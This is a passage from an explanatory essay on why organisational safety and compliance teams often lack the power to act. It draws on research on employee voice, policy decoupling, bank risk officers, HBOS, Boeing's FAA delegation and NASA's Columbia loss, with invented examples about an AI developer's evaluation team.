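The second belief would keep the invented team silent on day 9, since 3 break-ins in 20 attempts are not solid data. The third would stop it from taking the matter above the product director. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes such beliefs as absorbed from dealing with authority over time, so evaluators may bring them from a previous job. A new director who would listen may therefore hear nothing for months. A rule requiring the team to report unexplained results the day it gets them might help more than the director's willingness to listen, because a member who follows the rule isn't overstepping.

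### How a group can stay silent together

Suppose five evaluators all want a launch delayed. Each would gain 100 from the delay and lose 10 by speaking, and the director is more likely to agree when more of them speak.

| Number who speak | Chance of a delay | Added by the last person to speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 points |
| 2 | 10% | 5 points |
| 3 | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 | 50% | 20 points |
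| 5 | 70% | 20 points |

An evaluator who expects the others to keep quiet would add only 5 percentage points to the chance of an outcome worth 100 to her by speaking. She would gain 5 on average but lose 10, so she keeps quiet too. If all five expect silence, nobody speaks. But an evaluator who expects at least two others to speak would add 20 points, which outweighs the loss of 10. If all five speak, each has a 70% chance of the outcome and loses 10, for an average net gain of 60. Silence and speaking can both last because no evaluator gains by changing her behaviour alone.

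The team members could avoid all staying silent by talking privately before the meeting, since each may not know that the others share her worry. Talking would not be enough if three voices already gave the full 70%, because a fourth person would add nothing and might leave the objection to her colleagues. A memo with five signatures deals with both problems, and probably reduces the risk to each signer, because a manager can't easily sideline a whole team. The director may still point out that all five are relying on the same 20 attempts.

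### What software engineers report

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work and how they responded. They gathered 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Participants had been coding for 17 years on average, but their job was to build software, and only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Because participants volunteered for a study of ethical concerns, it can't show how common such concerns are.

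How far the engineers got depended strongly on what they objected to. One interviewee reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several prominent accidents had put everyone on edge, and the resulting investigation found a data entry mistake. In another job, the same man objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He was willing to speak both times, but his first request helped the firm do what it already wanted to do, while the second got in the way of that.

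An engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending itself but never said so, because he thought he might as well ask the founders to close the company. His pessimism was probably justified, but unlike the man with the insurance feature, he didn't test it.

The engineers found it easier to object if they had savings and harder if they had debts or dependants. If fired, some immigrants on work visas would have had to find another job quickly or leave the country. One interviewee had inherited life insurance money and no longer needed his salary. Two members of a team with the same mandate and manager can therefore differ widely in how able they feel to act.

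Some respondents found it harder to object to a friendly boss, and one interviewee said working remotely made objecting easier because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Psychological safety may reduce the fear of punishment without removing the discomfort of disappointing someone likeable.

A few engineers succeeded by pressuring management. One refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another interviewee said such ultimatums depend on leverage and work better when many employees make them together. Only one interviewee described trying to organise a union, and he was doing it alone.

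Engineers who work on AI give similar accounts. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) announces a study based on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many felt unable to introduce safeguards they wanted, which the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". These engineers blamed deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed.

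The announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees or explain how the researchers chose them. It also doesn't specify how many engineers had asked for a safeguard and been refused, and how many had only assumed they would be. Actual refusals would be evidence that engineers lacked the power to act, but those who assumed a refusal might include people with powers they never used. The researchers plan a larger survey, in which they could ask engineers whether they had ever requested a safeguard and been refused.

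Concerns of this kind extend beyond people who volunteer for interviews about ethics. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But developers can feel this regret whether an objection failed or nobody raised one.

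### Whether this blames the wrong people

Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the Manchester study, concludes that training individual engineers harder won't solve the problem and that employers have to change the conditions engineers work in. Widder and colleagues likewise want research and teaching to help engineers build the power to resolve problems they can already see. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* (2026) argues that AI researchers often lack the institutional capacity to influence how others deploy their work, including in military and surveillance systems, and that efforts to raise their awareness overlook this. On this view, focusing on what a team feels shifts the blame from the firm to the people it left powerless. A director could certainly do this after an accident by saying that the team could have asked.

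The objection is right about teams that have good reason to think they will fail. If a firm sends such a team on a course in speaking up, its members may come to believe that their chance of success is 20% when it is still 5%. On the figures above, each of them will then give up 10 for an average gain of 5. Members will raise more objections, and the firm will reject nearly all of them.

A team that doesn't believe it can use the veto it already has is unlikely to use a stronger one, so changing the structure alone may achieve little. The team may not be to blame for its timidity. Its false belief may have begun with a colleague's missed promotion or a director's bad temper, and the people with power are usually best placed to correct it. They can grant a costly request and let everyone know, or explain a refusal well enough for the team to see whether its evidence was the problem. Morrison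 and Milliken advise managers to seek out bad news regularly, reward those who bring it and back their words with action. They also warn that employees who have stopped trusting a firm may respond cynically to these efforts.

When a safety team feels unable to act, that can be a sign of a structural fault. Spreitzer reports that people feel more empowered when they have clear roles, access to information, and support from colleagues and superiors. These are correlations, and confident people may also be better at winning support. Even so, a firm whose safety team feels powerless has good reason to check whether the team can see the test logs before offering it confidence training. The firm can also ask the product director to write down which results would make him postpone a launch. If he can't name any, the team's doubts are probably well founded.

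## When a policy is adopted but not carried out

A firm may have a published policy of postponing launches when results are dangerous, yet employ a product director who can't name a result that would make him postpone one. Organisation researchers call such a lasting gap *decoupling*. The term covers gaps between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, and between its practice and the intended result.

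### How the gap arises

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and companies have so many offices and procedures that have little visible effect on daily work. They start from society's shared ideas about what a proper organisation looks like, such as that a hospital has certain departments and a large manufacturer has a safety office. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that conforms to them gains legitimacy, which makes it easier to get loans, donations and investment.

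Once the structures are adopted, following their rules strictly would often slow the work down, because the rules are general and the work varies from case to case. Close inspection would expose this mismatch, so organisations inspect little, keep their goals vague and leave people to sort out conflicts informally. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals define their task as treating patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job properly, and nobody needs to intend a deception.

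Meyer and Rowan list safety departments among the units that organisations value because outsiders value them, whether or not they measurably contribute to output. In their theory, one way organisations decouple policy from practice is by delegating work to professionals whom managers rarely check. A safety team may prize its independence, but being left alone could mean either that the firm trusts it or that its findings don't matter to anyone.

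The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992). She argued that US civil rights law forbade discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do about it. Employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures as visible proof of good faith, which researchers call symbolic compliance. Such offices can still have real effects. Edelman and Petterson found in 1999 that equal opportunity departments didn't make workforces more diverse on their own, but did expand recruitment programmes, which increased diversity, as Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly report in "Best Practices or Best Guesses" (2006).

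### Policy without practice, and practice without the result

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reviewed this research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that decoupling, usually understood as having a policy that nobody follows, also occurs when organisations follow their policies faithfully but don't get the result they want. They expected this second form to become more common, because outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what their policies say.

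The invented hospital-software firm had a privacy policy but wasn't carrying it out when its engineers showed the privacy reviewer only two of their thirty features. If they showed her all thirty, and she checked each one against the firm's privacy rules and had the faults corrected, the firm would be carrying out its policy. But the number of leaked records would stay the same if the leaks came from hospital staff sharing passwords.

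More backing from the engineers would close the gap between policy and practice but do nothing about the passwords. Checking the six steps from finding to change wouldn't reveal the problem either. The reviewer makes findings, the engineers accept them and the corrections last, so she may reasonably think she has plenty of capacity to act. She would have to count leaks as well as reviews to discover that she was working on the wrong problem.

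Checklists make this mistake easier to make. *Compliance Management Systems* describes systems that help managers identify their legal obligations, assign responsibility and track progress. A manager can see that her staff have completed every item and still not know whether the items reduce harm. AI engineers described box-ticking to the Manchester researchers, and it may involve either gap, depending on whether the person ticking the box has done the work.

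A compliance programme can even work against its purpose. Intel's was once a national model, according to the law review article *The Criminalization of Compliance*. New York's attorney general later alleged in a complaint that the programme's actual effect was to "school Intel executives in cover-up". Executives had urged colleagues to be careful about what they wrote and to delete messages after reading them. If the allegation was accurate, the executives had learnt from the programme what could incriminate them and used that knowledge to hide the evidence.

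### The argument that these teams exist for appearance

Some critics conclude that firms create specialist teams mainly to be seen to have them. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Outsiders reward firms for safety and compliance structures that they can see.
2. Outsiders cannot easily see what the firm does in practice.
3. Changing what the firm does is expensive.
4. Firms therefore create the teams and withhold the capacity to act.

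The claim about rewards has good support, especially when the reward comes from the law. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), observes that US law in fields from environmental protection to health care reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm can show that it has "effective" internal compliance structures. She argues that there is little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't.

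When Australian courts set penalties under competition and consumer law, they look for a substantial compliance programme that the firm has actively and successfully implemented, according to *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006). This gives firms a reason to carry out their policies, provided the court can tell an implemented programme from one that exists only on paper.

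Parker and Nielsen asked 999 of the 2,500 largest Australian businesses whether they had each of 21 elements of a good compliance system. Of these 999, 45% had a written compliance policy, 17% had outside professionals systematically audit them for breaches, and 12% had disciplined an employee for breaking the policy in the previous five years. The researchers call these systems "partial, symbolic and half-hearted".

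The order of those figures fits the appearance argument, since a policy is cheaper than an audit and easier to show to visitors. (The figure for discipline also depends on how many employees broke the rules.) But 46% of the businesses had a quarter of the elements or fewer, and more than half had no written policy. A firm that badly wanted to look compliant would surely have written one, so for many of these businesses neglect is a better explanation than pretence.

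In the 2003–04 financial year, the Australian regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Most firms could safely assume that it would never investigate them. Outsiders can also judge a firm by its products, but some products are easier to inspect than others. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect every car, and can discredit a bad one more easily than a badly educated school-leaver. A safety team's product is largely harm that didn't happen, which is at least as hard to inspect as an education. Lawsuits can reveal internal messages, as the Intel case did, but usually after the damage is done.

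Some effective measures are expensive, such as a three-week launch delay, but others are cheap. Kalev and colleagues studied ways of bringing more women and black employees into management at US firms. Committees drawn from several departments worked well and required neither extra staff nor expensive consultants, yet fewer than 20% of the workplaces had one by 2002. About 39% had diversity training, which can be costly and did little. Nobody had systematically compared these measures before, so it is unlikely that firms chose training because they knew it would fail. Many had probably copied other firms, which fits Meyer and Rowan's theory better than it fits a deliberate plan to withhold capacity.

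### What happened at 708 American workplaces

If firms generally created specialist staff for show, those staff should make no difference on average. Kalev and colleagues could test this because large US employers must report the race and sex of their managers to the federal government every year. They combined the reports of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with interviews about which measures each workplace had adopted, and when. They compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all the workplaces in a given year. A firm's long-standing attitude to diversity therefore can't explain the results.

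Some measures made particular people responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals and normally puts an officer in charge of them, while other workplaces appointed a committee or full-time staff. Diversity training and evaluations were meant to change how individual managers behaved. The table gives each group's average share of management jobs just before workplaces adopted a measure and the estimated share with the measure in place.

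| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Training for managers | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |

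All three groups made gains after workplaces introduced committees or full-time staff. After training, black women had a small loss and no group had a statistically reliable gain, though training did help white women at workplaces where somebody was also responsible for diversity. The gains were modest in absolute terms. Full-time staff raised black men's share of management by about 14%, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

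These averages are evidence against the view that such staff generally have no effect, though some teams may have had none. The study was also not an experiment, so the staff could be getting credit for someone else's decisions. For example, a new chief executive might appoint diversity staff and independently promote more women. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by adding markers for unknown events two or three years before each measure. The results barely changed, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

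The results for federal contractors are more mixed. The government ordered them to give an affirmative action officer authority, resources and access to top management. Yet full-time staff raised the odds that a manager was a black man by about 10% at contractors, compared with 27% at other workplaces. Teams that exist partly because an outsider demanded them may achieve less. But diversity training did better at contractors than elsewhere, so outside demands didn't make every measure merely symbolic.

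A safety team may not get similar results. The share of managers who are women is easy to calculate, and the government received that figure every year. No similar figure exists for the accidents a safety team has prevented, so an executive who ignores the team is less likely to have a bad number to report.

Parker and Nielsen's survey offers weaker support for the same view. Businesses with more compliance staff reported doing more in practice to obey the law. But the survey took place at one point in time, so it may be that businesses that already cared about the law hired more staff. Few businesses had many compliance staff. Around 14% had nobody working on compliance with this law, and another 45% had less than one full-time post.

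Even a finding of no effect wouldn't prove that a team was for show. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* describes a study of 974 employees of for-profit organisations by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues. Formal measures such as ethics training and advice hotlines predicted less deception only where employees were under strong informal pressure to break ethical standards. A sincere firm whose engineers already behave well might therefore gain little from an ethics team.

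### How a team created for show can gain force

A firm that sets up a team for appearance still has to staff it, and the people who apply may believe in the task. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a budgeting policy on paper while its officials went on allocating money as before. To keep up the appearance, the agency had to recruit people who could operate the new system. Recruits who believed in the system grew in number and influence, and the agency eventually began to carry the policy out.

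Something similar could happen at a firm that hires two safety evaluators because a large customer asked whether it had any. The firm needs only a paragraph for the customer, but the evaluators run real tests and send the results to the product director, who can then no longer say he didn't know about a fault. They can also quote the firm's policy in meetings, so a colleague who objects has to argue against what the firm has told its customers. Gaining influence this way takes time, and the staff who believe most strongly in the task may be the first to resign when they find they can't do it.

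Outsiders can help by checking whether a firm carries out its policy. In the American study, firms that signed government contracts had to pursue affirmative action, but signing alone did not increase diversity. When federal officials reviewed a contractor's compliance, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 8%, as did the odds of a manager being a black man. All three groups in the study made gains after lawsuits. In Australia, businesses that the regulator had investigated had more training, management accountability and performance checks than other businesses.

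The Australian figures describe what firms had set up, so they could reflect an improvement only in appearance. One lawyer told Parker and Nielsen that companies revamped their programmes after trouble with the regulator to reduce the penalty. The American figures are stronger evidence because they count people in jobs. A firm under scrutiny also has the easier option of rewriting its policy in vaguer terms. The gap between policy and practice then closes because the firm has promised less, and the team can no longer quote the original commitment.

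### Telling pretence from muddle

Companies under identical pressures can fail to carry out their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) found this in *Faking it or muddling through*, which drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Managers tended to fake compliance where outsiders knew much less than the company did. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, policies tended to go unimplemented because managers muddled through without agreeing on what to do.

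The people in a company may also have different motives. The chief executive who announces a safety team may be sincere, while the product director was never consulted and the finance department gives the team whatever money is left. Each of them can truthfully deny wanting a team for show. If one of them later admitted to wanting that, it would reveal little about the others' motives.

An observer can still compare how likely a piece of conduct would be under each explanation. Suppose she starts out thinking pretence and muddle equally likely at the hospital-software firm, then learns that the reviewer sees only two features in thirty. If she expects such a gap at 90% of pretending firms and 60% of muddled ones, the probability of pretence rises only from 50% to 60%. Somebody then tells the chief executive about the gap in writing, and a year later it is still there. If 90% of pretending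 firms would leave it unfixed, but only 30% of muddled ones, the probability of pretence rises to 82%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a gap that remains after a clear warning is much better evidence of pretence than a weak team is.

Refusing a request that would be easy to meet also counts against a firm. A director who turns down a three-week delay may be protecting the company's income, but that can't explain why he won't let evaluators see test logs that already exist. It is also a bad sign if the team's budget rises and falls with press attention, or if the firm stops collecting the data needed to tell whether the team's work reduces harm. If the policy openly leaves the final decision to an executive, and she reads the team's report before deciding, the firm is following its policy, so the team's lack of a veto is not in itself decoupling.

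The best evidence that a firm acts on its teams' advice is a concession that hurt its business and that it had no reason to expect outsiders to hear about, such as quietly postponing a launch because of an evaluator's memo. The firm can't have made such a decision for appearance, because it gains no reputation from it. Outsiders seldom learn of these cases, so they are likely to underestimate firms that follow their teams' advice without publicity. A firm that describes the episode after someone accuses it of pretence has an obvious interest in being believed, so dated minutes of the launch meeting, written before the accusation, would be more convincing than its later account.

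## Reporting lines, independence and vetoes in banks, aircraft makers and NASA

Outsiders can check a team's formal powers more easily than they can discover a concession made in private, because laws and company rules usually record who reports to whom and who may stop a launch. Four powers most affect whether a specialist team can act, and a firm can grant any of them without the others.

*Direct access to the board* lets the head of the team report to the directors without going through the chief executive. This helps findings reach people who can decide on them, though the directors may still reject them. *Control of its own budget and staff* affects whether the team can make findings at all, since a manager who dislikes its reports could otherwise leave its vacancies unfilled. *Protection from dismissal* makes speaking up less risky for the team's members. A *veto* is a decision right,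 and the only one of the four that lets the team stop something without anyone else's agreement.

### Risk officers at American banks

Many banks have a chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole firm. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much standing these officers had at 72 US bank holding companies between 1994 and 2009. The 72 were the publicly listed companies among the 100 largest, and they held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Mostly from public filings, the researchers collected six facts about each company for each year:

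- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer ranked as an executive of the company
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

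They combined these into a single index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to facts that tend to vary together, so they didn't have to decide which fact mattered most. The pay comparison is partly a guess, because companies have to disclose pay only for their top five executives. If the risk officer wasn't one of them, the researchers assumed the officer earned just less than the fifth.

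The main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was between 5% and 13% lower, depending on the statistical model. For a bank with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean a fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007–08. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities as well, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size.

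All the banks had a risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having one can't by itself explain why some did worse that year. The officer's standing varied much more from bank to bank. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records.

Ellul and Yerramilli also separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee. Higher profits in the crisis went mainly with the officer's pay. Fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns went mainly with a committee that was experienced and met often. This should interest any team offered a direct line to the board. In 69% of the yearly records, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, so an officer with excellent access might have been explaining mortgage securities to people who had never handled one. (Neither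 measure alone had a reliable link with tail risk over the longer period when the researchers compared each bank with itself.)

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at reporting lines more directly. In a sample of up to 372 US banks, those whose chief risk officer reported straight to the board did better in the crisis, as measured by share returns and return on equity. These measures reflect how a bank fared but not how much risk it had taken, and a crisis is when caution is most likely to improve them. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their index and share returns in ordinary years, so shareholders may see little reason to want a powerful risk officer before a crisis.

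### Whether strong officers make banks careful

A cautious bank may lend carefully and also appoint a senior risk officer. It will probably lose less in a crisis than a reckless bank with a junior one, but it might have done just as well if its officer had done nothing. The correlation between a risk officer's seniority and a bank's losses can also understate the officer's effect. If banks that take large risks hire strong officers to control them, those banks could still look dangerous even though the officers reduce the risk a great deal.

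Banks whose shares fell most in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had a lower index over the following decade and didn't strengthen their risk management any more than other banks did. This fits the explanation about cautious banks better than the idea that banks choose strong officers to offset large risks. If they did, the banks that had just been hurt should have strengthened their risk management most.

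The link between the index and tail risk held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, as Kalev and colleagues did with workplaces. A new chief executive could still have changed both, so they also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude to risk shouldn't affect what its peers did, and the link still held.

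The method is imperfect because the behaviour of a bank's peers might be connected to its later risks in other ways. Banks of similar size face similar markets, and a 1999 law had just relaxed some limits on what they could do. The researchers think that strong risk officers restrain risk, and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both the officers' strength and the risks it takes. They say these two effects are very difficult to separate. Their tests make it unlikely that risk officers exist only to satisfy supervisors, but the size of the officers' effect remains uncertain.

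None of the six facts in the index shows whether the officer had a veto, a protected budget or protection from dismissal. High pay might be a sign of all three, but it also gives an officer more to lose by annoying the chief executive.

### The dismissal of Paul Moore

Sir James Crosby, chief executive of the British bank HBOS, effectively sacked its head of group regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004, according to the Sunday Herald. The bank failed four years later. Fraser reports in *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby’s claims* that Moore pointed out the regulator required the bank to have someone in his role. That requirement did not protect Moore from losing the job.

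Moore later gave evidence to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he described a "threatening" culture in which senior executives ignored his warnings and staff who checked others' work were treated unpleasantly. He also objected to the reporting lines, which required him to take his concerns to executives who were responsible for growth and might not act on a concern that hindered it.

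KPMG, the bank's auditor, examined Moore's allegations. Moore considered this a conflict of interest because KPMG had a commercial relationship with the bank. Crosby gave the commission a different account of the dismissal, which Moore called "a total misrepresentation". The bank's later failure can't settle their dispute over why Moore was dismissed, because a badly run bank can still dismiss someone for an unrelated reason.

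The commission did conclude that HBOS had been badly run. It estimated that losses in three divisions would have made the bank insolvent however it was funded, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013). It called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose", as quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2013). Easier access to those directors might not have helped Moore much.

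A rule that only HBOS's board could dismiss Paul Moore, and only after an inquiry by someone with no other business with the bank, would have met his complaint about KPMG and made it harder for one executive to remove him. It wouldn't have obliged anyone to act on his warnings while he stayed.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some manufacturers' employees check their company's designs and aircraft against its rules and give approvals on its behalf. These employees belong to a unit inside the company, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, and the company pays their salaries. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture* (2024).

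This has an advantage, because an engineer who works at Boeing can look at the drawings and question the designer in person. Commercial aviation deaths in the United States, relative to the number of passengers, also fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

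The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported several instances in which Boeing employees authorised to work for the FAA had failed to alert it to possible safety or certification problems. It also reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so the specialists did not have the final decision even when it was made outside the company. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit. Such letters open an inquiry but do not establish that the pressure occurred.

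In December 2020 Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's oversight of these employees. The law also required an expert review of how manufacturers used their delegated powers (Forecast International, *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture*, 2024). The review panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on seven surveys, over 250 interviews and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Interviewees, including members of the unit, questioned whether Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation. The panel also did not find objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's claims (Isidore and Wallace, *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, 2024).

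Boeing had by then restructured the unit. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reproduces the panel's finding that the new structure was better but still left opportunities for retaliation through salaries and "furlough ranking", the order in which staff would go on unpaid leave. A rule against dismissing checkers is therefore not enough, because an engineer who refuses an approval may still stop getting raises.

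An opportunity for retaliation is not evidence that it happened, but at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing a senator told members of the panel that interference was still occurring. The senator also said the FAA had cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days. The panel had made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. By September 2024 the FAA had agreed with all of them and was tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Completing a recommendation may only mean that Boeing has rewritten a procedure, so finding out whether the unit's members feel safer refusing an approval would require asking them again.

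### NASA's safety staff before the loss of Columbia

NASA had no product to sell, but it had a launch schedule and a shrinking budget. When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its cost and schedule as well as its safety, and for any waivers of technical requirements. They bought safety services from NASA's regional centres, so the programme's budget affected how much safety work they could buy. The board wrote that programmes sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

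One official in Houston advised the programme's manager on safety. He also ran the review that informed headquarters about safety before each launch, so he was supposed to independently assess his own work.

The safety staff had considerable formal power, but they were largely silent at the meetings that dealt with the foam strike. NASA told the investigating board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", and a safety office at headquarters signed the certificate declaring each shuttle ready to fly. The board blamed the staff's silence on their lack of expertise and resources independent of the programme. They could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information.

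Engineers assessing the damage to Columbia asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

NASA had heard similar advice for years. In 1986, after the shuttle Challenger exploded, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that had direct authority and was independent of the programmes. NASA created the office but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on programmes and centres for funding. Congress's auditors called for central funding in 1990, but NASA didn't introduce it. A review in 1999 again found that the safety organisation wasn't independent enough.

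### An authority outside the programme

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard reporting systems and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over everyone who worked on shuttle safety.

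Control over waivers mattered because the programme had granted so many. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick.

The board took the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme as one of its models. There, too, the people who set and waive the technical requirements don't control the budget or schedule. The Navy had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Their failure rate was 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets.

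These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the board chose organisations with good records and then described how they worked. It didn't look for organisations that had an independent authority and still suffered accidents. The commercial rockets may also have differed from the Air Force's in ways other than who checked them. The evidence against NASA's old arrangement is stronger, since the board could trace the money and the overlapping jobs in detail.

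NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to comply fully with the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendations, according to PBS (2003). NASA's response to the Challenger report had shown that much of a recommendation's intent could be lost when the agency turned it into an organisational structure. The Board therefore asked for a detailed plan before shuttles flew again and for annual progress reports to Congress.

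### What distance costs

Independent teams usually work at some distance from the people doing the work, who know most about what is going wrong. NASA had already moved its staff further from the work when it began handing shuttle operations to a single company in 1996 and replaced much of its direct inspection with reviews and performance figures. It also cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. The board concluded that NASA had lost expertise and become more dependent on the contractor to find problems. Banks have a similar problem, because traders can change a bank's risks faster than even a skilled risk team can follow.

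Distance can also reduce trust. Engineers may tell a colleague about a fault because she might help them fix it, but they have less reason to tell an inspector from another building who can only hold up their launch. Aghion and Tirole's argument about withheld information supports the same conclusion when the inspector and the engineers want different things.

Working closely with a department can also make staff less able to judge its work. At NASA's launch site in Florida, quality staff worked inside the department that prepared the shuttles, and the board worried that they would become too "familiar" with the work. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can trade off.

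| Where the team sits and who pays it | Faults it learns of | Share of those it presses | Faults pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the project, which pays it | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| In a separate office with its own budget | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| With the project, but paid by headquarters | 70% | 70% | 49% |

With these numbers, the separate office does better than the team the project pays. If it learnt of only 25% of faults, it would press 20% of all faults and do worse. The third arrangement does best because where people sit largely determines what they hear, while the person who sets their pay can affect what they are willing to repeat. A firm can often change where people sit and who sets their pay separately.

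Boeing's unit is close to the work but is not paid separately. The Navy's reactor programme has an independent headquarters but regularly rotates its key staff through field jobs so that they stay familiar with the work. The authority proposed for NASA would have got its information by running the hazard reporting and analysing the reports itself. That requires a second group of expensive engineers, which a firm with a six-person safety team may find hard to justify.

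### Why a veto may go unused

Whoever signed NASA's flight certificates could presumably have refused. The board also found that managers sometimes disregarded safety "time-outs", the pauses that staff were supposed to be able to call. A right gives its holder little power if colleagues ignore it, and even a veto that everyone respects may go unused if its holder suffers each time they use it.

Suppose the AI developer in the invented case gives the head of its evaluation team the power to delay a launch by a week. The firm loses 5 from a week's delay and would lose 100 from launching a dangerous model. If a week is enough to find and fix the danger, the firm gains from a delay whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The head of the team loses 2 in goodwill each time she delays a launch, and would lose 10 if a danger she had let through came to light. She therefore uses the veto only when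 the chance of danger is above 20%. When the chance is between 5% and 20%, she lets the launch go ahead even though the firm would be better off if she delayed it.

Her colleagues' view of the delays helps explain her reluctance. If she delays every launch with a 10% chance of danger, the firm gains 5 on average each time. But nine of every ten delays will turn out to have been unnecessary, and each of those will have held up her colleagues for a week. She may therefore look to them as if she is nearly always wrong, even though she is using her veto exactly as the firm should want.

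Objecting late is also harder. Stopping a launch after the firm has announced the date is much more embarrassing than questioning the design three months earlier, when a specialist may be able to use everyday influence instead of formal power. A body that intervenes even later, such as the OpenAI board committee that can reverse safety decisions, may have to undo a decision that others have already acted on.

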